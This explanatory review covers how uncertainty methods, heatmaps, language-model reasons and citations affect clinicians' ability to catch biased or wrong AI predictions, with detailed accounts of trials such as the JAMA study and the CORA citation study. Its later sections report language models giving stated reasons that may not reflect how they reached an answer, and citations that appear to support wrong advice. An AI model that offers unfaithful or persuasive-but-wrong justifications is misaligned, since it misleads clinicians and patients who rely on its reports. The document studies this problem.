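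Kladny and colleagues also discuss a stricter guarantee that applies to the one calibration set a hospital has. It allows for the possibility that the set is unrepresentative by chance, but they find that it gives a useful level of coverage only with very large calibration sets. A hospital with a few dozen labelled cases therefore can't rely on the nominal 90% coverage.

### An average guarantee is not a guarantee for each patient

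Even with plenty of calibration cases, 90% coverage is an average over patients. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 patients have a common form of a disease and 10 have a rare form. If the sets contain the correct label for 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones, overall coverage is 90%. A doctor who applied that figure to a patient with the rare form would badly overestimate the chance that the set contains the correct label.

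No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible patient without further assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they know about, such as children or patients from one ward. But each group then needs enough calibration cases, and a rare-disease group with only 10 would have the problem Kladny and colleagues found.

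Sets are also easy to misinterpret when a model gives only yes-or-no answers. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease, treats a set with one label as a certain prediction and a set with both labels as an uncertain one. This is a sensible way to sort patients, but "certain" is too strong. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients get both labels, the other 70 get one, and overall coverage is 90%. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all 10 errors fall among the 70 patients with a single label, which makes about one in seven of these "certain" predictions wrong.

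### When a confident model is wrong

Propagation shows how much a prediction changes when the developers vary something, so it can't reveal a fault that stays the same in every run, such as a shortcut.

Suppose a hospital trains 20 networks to detect a collapsed lung, and all 20 learn the chest-drain shortcut. A new patient has a collapsed lung but no drain, and the networks give him probabilities between 3% and 6%. (The figures are again invented.) Their close agreement is misleading because they have all made the same mistake.

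A wrong label has the same effect. A correct interval from the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have covered the patient's future costs, but it would not have measured her unmet need for care.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem either. If the calibration X-rays come from the same hospital, most of the patients with a collapsed lung will have drains, and the prediction sets can reach 90% coverage while missing nearly all the untreated patients. Recalibrating on enough untreated patients would restore the coverage, but mainly by giving many of them both labels. Sets that suddenly grow in a new group of patients are a useful warning, but someone would still have to examine the X-rays, or cover the drains and rerun the networks, to find out why.

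## Do explanations help clinicians catch biased or wrong predictions?

If every network in an ensemble has learned the same shortcut, comparing their predictions won't reveal it, but an explanation might. If the heatmap for a predicted collapsed lung highlights the chest drain, a radiologist who notices this has good reason to doubt the prediction. American and European rules both rely partly on clinicians to make such checks. Experiments so far suggest that clinicians often fail to catch these problems, although few had designs that could settle the question.

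### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares doctors' performance using the same model with and without explanations. If researchers compare doctors working alone with doctors who get both a prediction and an explanation, any improvement may come from the prediction alone. The test also has to include some wrong predictions. When all the advice is right, anything that makes doctors more likely to follow it will seem to improve their judgement.

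Researchers need to report how often clinicians accept correct predictions and how often they reject incorrect ones, because overall accuracy can improve even when clinicians catch fewer of the model's errors. In a hypothetical example, a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Without explanations, clinicians accept 70 of the 80 correct predictions and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 76 of the correct predictions but reject only 6 of the wrong ones, so they make 82 correct decisions while catching four fewer errors.

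Deciding which advice is wrong can be difficult. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. There is no single correct dose, so the researchers first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with the "safe" and "unsafe" ratings of the AI's advice 93% of the time.

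The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right. *Fool Me Once* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the prediction were both correct or both incorrect, but harmed it when the two didn't match, such as when a correct prediction came with an inaccurate explanation. Researchers can test how closely clinicians read explanations by planting faulty ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the patient's features without telling the clinicians.

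It also matters whether the explanations came from a real method or were invented by people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies. It excluded any in which people had made up the predictions or the explanations, because real methods have limitations that an invented explanation may lack. This criterion would exclude several of the best-known experiments with clinicians.

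### The JAMA trial

The trial that comes closest to meeting these requirements appeared in *JAMA* in December 2023. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The patients in the test had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

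Each clinician reviewed up to nine vignettes, or case descriptions, in an online survey. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged each of the three diagnoses separately. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two vignettes included no model predictions, the next six included them, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

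The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. In three of the six vignettes with predictions, the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three from a systematically biased one. Syfrah, a website that republishes the registrations of clinical trials, lists three versions of the bias:

- The model always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
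- It always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave a high score for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The clinicians didn't know which kind of prediction they were seeing.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well as predictions, while 231 saw predictions alone. Whenever a score was above 50, the explanation group saw a Grad-CAM heatmap over the X-ray. Sjoding told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023) that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted body fat in overweight patients and areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Neither is a sign of the disease the model was predicting, so the heatmaps contained real clues to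 the bias.

Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how this changed:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

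The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Their accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What a difference of 2.3 points can and can't rule out

The 95% interval for that difference runs from -2.7 to 7.2 points, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The range includes zero, so the heatmaps may not have protected the clinicians at all. It also includes a small harm, about three more wrong judgements in every 100, and a substantial benefit, about seven fewer. A benefit of 7.2 points would recover well over half of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

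Heatmaps may therefore still help somewhat against bias, though people sometimes cite the trial as showing that they are useless. They are unlikely to undo the biased model's effect completely. To return clinicians to their performance without a model, heatmaps would have had to add about 11 points, which is well outside the interval. In the separate comparison with baseline, even the most favourable limit leaves clinicians with heatmaps 4.9 points worse off than they were on their own.

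There is also little sign that the heatmaps worked mainly by exposing errors, which should have made them much more helpful with the biased model than with the standard one. They added 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one, but both figures are too uncertain to establish a difference.

A hospital might still prefer to have the heatmaps. If the trial's estimates are right, the model without heatmaps would lower overall accuracy once the bias affected more than about 20% of patients, compared with about 33% for the model with heatmaps. These thresholds are rough because the estimates are uncertain. In an American hospital, a bias triggered by a body mass index of 30 could easily affect more than a third of patients.

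The trial's design limits how far its result applies. Its main outcome was clinicians' accuracy with each kind of model, which is close to how often they rejected wrong advice but not the same, because a biased model can be right by chance, as when it predicts heart failure in an obese patient who does have it. Each clinician also saw only three vignettes with biased predictions, too few to learn a pattern that someone using the model every day might notice. But the biases were crude and the maps highlighted irrelevant tissue, so a subtler fault in a real model could be harder to catch.

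Physician's Weekly (2023) quotes the researchers' suitably cautious conclusion that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

### Three experiments on the same X-rays

Three other experiments gave doctors advice about chest X-rays, and all three drew on largely the same set of eight cases.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), the earliest study in this section, shows how readily doctors accept bad advice, though it didn't test explanations. The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups of doctors were far more accurate when the advice was correct, and the label made no significant difference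 to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much.

Each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both diagnoses wrong, while another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors got both right. With so few cases per doctor, some of this variation must be chance, so these results don't justify dividing doctors into a gullible type and a sceptical type.

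Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. They analysed 222 doctors' answers to six cases. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among doctors in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4% among radiologists, though the difference among radiologists could have been due to chance. All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the marks help doctors catch errors. Marks that only made doctors more likely to follow the advice would have produced the same benefit.

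Wrong advice returned in a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Their 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, used a fictional assistant that the researchers described as being about as good as an expert. Again, six of each doctor's eight cases came with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Half of the design concerned the type of explanation. Some doctors saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison:

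| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box was clearly better when the advice was correct. When the advice was incorrect, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the difference was well within chance. Only about 430 readings involved incorrect advice. A rough calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval from about 11 points worse with the box to about 6 points better, so either explanation could still be meaningfully safer.

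How well the doctors resisted wrong advice depended heavily on the case. Among those who saw a comparison image, 14 of 24 found a pneumonia that the assistant had labeled as congestion, but only 2 of 31 found a broken rib that it had labeled as a nodule. This variation is a good reason to interpret the average from eight X-rays cautiously, particularly when several experiments use the same ones.

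The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can compare the two explanations but can't show whether either made wrong advice easier or harder to reject.

### Melanoma, pregnancy scans and sleep

Outside chest X-rays, researchers have tried explanations designed to resemble clinicians' reasoning. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that supports each diagnosis of a melanoma or a harmless mole with features dermatologists look for. In a three-phase study, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more with these explanations than with plain predictions, but they were not significantly more accurate. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may not be an improvement, since a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask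 for a second opinion.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance more directly. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. They worked first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, which compared parts of the image with parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and because the stages came in a fixed order, practice could account for some of it.

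Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when a clinician relies on the model's estimate if it is closer to the truth than her own, and doesn't if it is further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, again a difference that could be due to chance. In the final stage, clinicians failed to rely on a better estimate from the model more than twice as often as they relied on a worse one. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time. But this was partly because the task was unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetus and the researchers had asked them to judge its age by eye.

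Participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate when they saw explanations. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

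The most encouraging result comes from a study of eight specialists who score sleep recordings for arousals, brief disturbances visible in the brain's electrical activity that help to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared manual scoring with scoring assisted by an opaque or a transparent version of the same model. The specialists had this help either from the start or as a check on their finished scoring. When they used the transparent version as a final check, they were about 30% better at identifying individual arousals than with the opaque version. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

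The improvement may not come from explanations alone. Besides the signals that had influenced a detection, the transparent version showed the model's confidence and the threshold it used, which specialists could have used to find doubtful detections. The main performance measure penalises missed arousals more than false alarms, so it doesn't separate accepting correct detections from rejecting wrong ones. Both the model and the specialists who used it outperformed specialists working alone, but the researchers judged performance by the same clinical standard they had used to train the model, which favours agreement with the model.

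The studies differ in two features that decide what they can show about catching errors:

| Study | Same advice with and without explanations? | Did it separate wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA trial | Yes | Yes, by comparing a standard and a biased model |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | No, it varied only the source label | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No, all the advice was correct |
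| Prinster and colleagues | No, it compared two explanations | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | No, the main comparison was average accuracy |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Yes, in a fixed order | Yes, by scoring reliance on better and worse estimates |
| Kraft and colleagues | Yes, but with other information added | No, the main measure combined both kinds of error |

Only the JAMA trial and the pregnancy study have both features, and the pregnancy study had ten participants.

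### Why counting studies doesn't settle it

Reviews can draw on more experiments, though not necessarily better ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with a model. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that performance got worse.

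This count is a poor guide to whether explanations help, because "no effect" usually means that a study found no statistically significant effect, and small studies often miss real ones. If explanations helped in all 13 studies and each study had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, about five would report an improvement, and five did. The count could also be the same if explanations help in some settings and do nothing or cause harm in others.

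A more serious problem is that a study's result depends on how much of the advice is correct. In another invented example, an explanation makes doctors accept 10 more of every 100 yes-or-no answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. If 90% of the advice in a study is correct, the doctors' accuracy rises by 8 points. If half is correct, accuracy doesn't change, and if only 30% is correct, it falls by 4 points. These studies would count as "better", "no effect" and "worse", although the explanation changed the doctors' behaviour in the same way each time.

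The studies in the count also tested quite different things. Jackson and colleagues included any feature that its developers described as explaining or clarifying a model's advice. The five improvements appear to include the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which one explanation worked better than another but neither was compared with advice alone. Of the 45 studies in the whole review, 12 used simulated models and only two took place in real clinical settings.

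The review describes three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect predictions, and two in which they made clinicians more likely to accept correct ones. One of these studies found both effects. These results fit the idea that explanations often make clinicians more willing to agree with a model without making them much better at telling when they should.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. They call this research "methodologically fragile". They counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however well it was designed. The sleep study had too few clinicians to meet this threshold, and the pregnancy study only just meets it.

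Their review reports that in several studies, explanations by similar cases or named concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Heatmaps and similar methods mostly improved opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. This difference is plausible, since a heatmap doesn't identify what it marks. But there are too few sound studies to rank the methods, and in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, a box around part of the X-ray worked better than a similar case when the advice was correct.

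Realistic tests are also scarce. Kraft and colleagues cite surveys in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involved people, and about 5% had real users do their actual work.

### The clue may be too hard to read

One proposed reason for these failures is that clinicians must guess which feature in the heatmap's marked area influenced the prediction. Chanda and colleagues give the example of an area that contains both a suspicious feature and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

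To detect the first bias from the heatmap, a clinician in the JAMA trial had to notice that it marked bone instead of lung, remember that older people tend to have thinner bones, and suspect that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. The heatmap that marked body fat was perhaps an easier clue to the second bias. No heatmap could have pointed clearly to the third bias, because a filter changes the whole X-ray.

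In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated heatmaps as harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation (2.7 compared with 3.2 out of 5). Participants also made more false diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other type of explanation, but this comparison is weak because they saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each type, and some images may have been harder than others.

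Unreadable heatmaps don't seem to be the whole problem, because accuracy didn't significantly improve with the melanoma system's clearer explanations. The boxes in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues were also easy to read, but radiologists had drawn them to imitate a high-performing system, so a doctor who received wrong advice saw a sensible-looking box beside it. The experiment therefore tests whether a good-looking explanation makes wrong advice persuasive. It can't show whether a bad-looking explanation helps doctors recognize wrong advice, which is the protection that supporters of explanations usually have in mind. The JAMA trial tests that.

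### Would training help?

Many clinicians don't know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants in the JAMA trial were unaware that a model could be systematically biased against patients with certain characteristics. Fewer than a third had used decision-support tools before. Jabbour's account of the result is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

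There is little evidence that teaching clinicians to read heatmaps would help them catch biased or wrong predictions. Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust in it. In the studies that looked at knowledge of AI and performance, knowing more either made no difference or was associated with worse decisions. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors who said they knew more about AI were more often right. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so those doctors may just have been more willing to accept it.

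Clinicians may need training on a model's specific biases rather than general lessons. Those in the JAMA trial would probably have gained more from a one-sentence warning that the model overestimates heart failure in obese patients. They could have acted on it without interpreting a heatmap. However, someone would first have to find the bias by testing the model on many patients, and the trial didn't test whether such a warning works. In the earlier experiment with dog-breed models, a warning about possible shortcuts lowered people's ratings of a faulty model only when they could also see how much it relied on the shortcut.

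### An explanation can look like competence

People may also trust a system because it gives explanations, without examining what those explanations show. Prinster and colleagues tried to measure this "simple trust" by how quickly doctors agreed with the advice. Doctors agreed faster when they saw a box than when they saw a comparison image, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. They seemed unaware of this influence, since the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they said the advice was.

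Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust in a model. In the pregnancy study, seeing the model's reasons didn't raise trust and may have lowered it slightly. Some clinicians said the explanations were confusing or didn't match how they would judge an image themselves. Yet clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly. Of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured trust or similar attitudes, four found that explanations raised it, three that they lowered it, and three that they made no difference. Some of the decreases occurred when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is when trust should fall.

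An explanation that looks bad should lower a clinician's trust in a wrong prediction. The danger is greatest when a wrong prediction comes with an explanation that looks good. Developers could make this more common by refining explanations until clinicians like them, because doing so may remove the oddities that would have revealed an error.

### Too little time, or no better answer

Checking an explanation takes time that a busy clinician may not have. The sleep study partly supports this, because using the model as a final check took longer and produced better results. Most of the specialists still preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Hospital staff might therefore gradually adopt the less careful way of working.

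But doctors also accepted wrong advice in online experiments, where no patient was waiting. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, doctors spent about 20 seconds on the advice, and there was no evidence that they spent longer when it was wrong. More time can help only if something prompts doctors to use it. Participants earning a $10 gift card may also have their own reasons to hurry, so these experiments don't show how the same doctors would behave with more at stake.

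A clinician who spots the fault still has to make the diagnosis. If she saw that the model was reacting to body fat, she would know to ignore its score for heart failure, but she wouldn't know whether the patient had heart failure. Rejecting the advice would at best return her to her unaided accuracy, and in the JAMA trial, clinicians without a model were wrong in 27% of their judgements. This may be part of why doctors stay with advice they doubt. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some of them apparently had doubts but no better answer.

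### Novices and experts

Specialists are more likely than non-specialists to reject wrong advice, but they still sometimes follow it. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated incorrect advice as clearly poorer than correct advice, while doctors from other fields saw much less difference. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review also found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. However, more than a quarter of the radiologists in the 2021 experiment followed wrong advice to a wrong diagnosis both times they received it.

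It is less certain than the literature often suggests that explanations help novices more than experts. Researchers commonly cite the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues as evidence, because the improvement was statistically significant among non-radiologists (5.7%, P = 0.042) but not among radiologists (3.4%, P = 0.120). But the two improvements are fairly close, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Radiologists also had less room to improve on most of the cases, and the explanations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest one.

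When the advice was correct, Prinster and colleagues found that non-radiologists did better with a box than with a comparison image only if the assistant reported high confidence. Radiologists did better with the box only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that high reported confidence easily swayed non-experts, while experts were especially sceptical when the assistant reported low confidence and offered only a comparison. This result depends on a three-way interaction in one experiment, so it needs replication before hospitals design different screens for different staff.

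The novices' larger gain, if it is real, may also come with a greater risk of being misled. A non-specialist who can't judge an X-ray well has more to gain from a mark that shows her where to look, but for the same reason she is less able to tell when the mark is in the wrong place. Developers especially hope to help people in this position, such as an emergency doctor reading an X-ray at night with no radiologist available. None of these experiments shows that an explanation would protect her from a confident but wrong prediction.

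## Do written reasons and citations from language models help clinicians judge an answer?

Clinicians increasingly ask language models such as ChatGPT for help with diagnosis. These programs produce text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before. Their answers usually include a reason in ordinary medical language, and sometimes links to sources. Unlike a heatmap, which only marks an area of an image, a written reason can name the finding there, as in "the base of the left lung is cloudy, which suggests pneumonia".

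### A reason made of text

Software calculates a Grad-CAM heatmap from the network's internal values, so the map has some connection to the prediction even when it is hard to read. A language model generates its stated reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

If a language model's answer is that a patient probably has sepsis because her lactate is 4.1 and her heart rate is 125, her doctor can check the record for those results and judge from training whether they point to sepsis. But the doctor can't tell from the explanation whether those results led the model to its answer. To find out, someone would have to change the lactate to a normal value, run the model again and see whether the answer changed.

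Many models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that these steps become part of the text from which the model generates its answer, and that they tend to make the answer more accurate. The steps can therefore influence the answer, unlike a reason written afterwards. But the steps may still leave out whatever mattered most, and users often see only a summary of them, sometimes written by a smaller model.

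Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons. This seems too strong, because the doctor's first two checks work whether or not the reason is faithful. If the model writes that the lactate is 4.1 and the record says 1.4, she has found a mistake. The danger is that she finds no mistake in either check and concludes that the answer must be right.

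### How faithful are the reasons in medical tasks?

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations of clinical answers are stable, whether they survive a harmless rewording of the question, and whether the stated reasons drive the answer, which the paper calls causal faithfulness. Correct answers often scored lower on causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. The paper compares a model that gives correct but unfaithfully explained answers to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium, and so will do well in a multiple-choice exam without working anything out.

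Part of this pattern could come from how the test works rather than from unfaithful reasons. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a cloudy lung, and the model gives all three as reasons for diagnosing pneumonia. If someone deletes the fever, the model should still answer pneumonia, as a good doctor would. Models are more likely to be right when several signs support the same diagnosis, so a test that removed one reason at a time would make correct answers look less faithful. Even so, a clinician can't treat a model's accuracy as evidence that its reasons are faithful.

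Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make up for a bad answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced this benefit, and additional chain-of-thought text did not restore it.

### How a model comes to cite a source

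Citations seem to offer a way round the problem of faithfulness, because the clinician can read the source herself and ignore how the model reached its answer. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the language model along with the question. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system of this kind for skin diseases, called CORA. It works as follows:

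1. The developers collect documents and cut them into short passages. CORA's collection contains 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports.
2. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. When a question arrives, a language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The software then finds the 50 passages closest in meaning.
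4. The language model judges whether these contain enough information. If not, it identifies what is missing, rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds.
5. Another program ranks the passages and sends the best ten to the language model that will answer.
6. That model answers using only those passages, and lists the ones it used.

Retrieval helped weaker models most. On multiple-choice exam questions, it raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. The gains were larger on case reports published after the models were trained, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the questions for which the search found enough material, fewer than half of the total.

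The list in step 6 is generated text too, so a passage can appear in it without having affected the answer.

### Two ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not support the answer. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians judge CORA's citations for each of 192 questions, and the physicians rated only 60.6% of the cited passages as supportive. A clinician can catch this failure by reading the passage.

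A source that appears to support a wrong answer can be hard to catch. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat Lyme disease in a pregnant woman. The model recommends doxycycline and cites a guideline that names it as the standard treatment for adults. The passage is genuine and covers the right disease and drug. But doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, which the passage doesn't mention.

Supportive citations were still a useful sign that CORA was right. Its answer was correct for 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supportive citation, and for 65.8% of the others. However, these percentages imply that CORA got about 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and that most raters found at least one supportive citation for about 11 of those wrong answers.

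### What 46 physicians did with the citations

The same study then tested how citations relate to the decisions of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

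For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, but no written argument, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

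The researchers calculated two reliance rates, each limited to decisions where CORA's advice could make a difference:

- Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted CORA's correct answer after getting the question wrong themselves. They did so in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is how often physicians kept their own correct answer when CORA's was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

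A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. One who always ignored it would score the reverse. Both rates differed sharply depending on whether the physician judged at least one citation supportive:

| Decision | No supportive citation | At least one supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
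| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they found no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, a weakness in the design because some of the improvement might have come from thinking again. A second look alone seems to have done little, since all 110 corrections happened when CORA was right, and nobody reached the correct answer in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's suggestion were both wrong. However, CORA's wrong suggestion might have discouraged further thought in those 44 decisions.

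The counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. The sonographers in the pregnancy study would likewise have done better on average by always copying their model.

### Did the citations mislead them?

Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answers, and the researchers did not randomise how well the citations supported those answers. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read the cited passage more generously. In that case, her rating resulted partly from already being persuaded, perhaps by something other than the citation.

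The comparison for wrong advice is also based on only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for resistance runs from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, but its true size is very uncertain. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether citations made wrong advice more persuasive than it would have been without them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting, contradicting or merely on-topic sources, or with no source.

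In one respect, the study probably overstates how useful citations are, because the physicians had to read and rate every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted. People rarely check this thoroughly when they have a choice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an experiment in which participants opened at least one of a language model's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

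Written reasons may make people less likely to check sources. Warren and colleagues asked 208 online workers, not clinicians, to decide whether to accept a model's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open the underlying documents with a click. They used the documents less often when the verdict came with a written explanation, though they relied on them when the explanation seemed inadequate. If clinicians behave similarly, a plausible explanation could keep them from reading a source that would have exposed a mistake by the model.

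### Lay people and primary care physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two large experiments that tested written reasons. An image network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, then wrote reasons for them. These reasons couldn't be a record of how the network had reached its diagnoses, because a different model had written them.

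In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The network was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | When the advice was correct | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | -14.6 |
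| Diagnosis, confidence and written reason | +13.4 | -21.1 |

Heatmaps and similar images fell between the two. Participants still gained most overall from written reasons, because most of the advice was correct. On these figures, written reasons would do better than the diagnosis alone if the network was right more than about 58% of the time, although each wrong diagnosis would mislead more people.

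The written reasons rarely included a sign that wasn't in the photograph. More often, they relied on vague criteria that the image only partly met. The network had called one harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. This is a recognised warning sign, and a lay reader looking at the mole could agree that the halves were different.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to name the skin disease in each photograph with up to three guesses. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* makes the same point.

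The result is weaker than it sounds, because only 11.5% of the physicians' first guesses were correct without help, so wrong advice had few correct guesses to overturn. In the citation study, where physicians got most questions right on their own, wrong advice did overturn correct answers.

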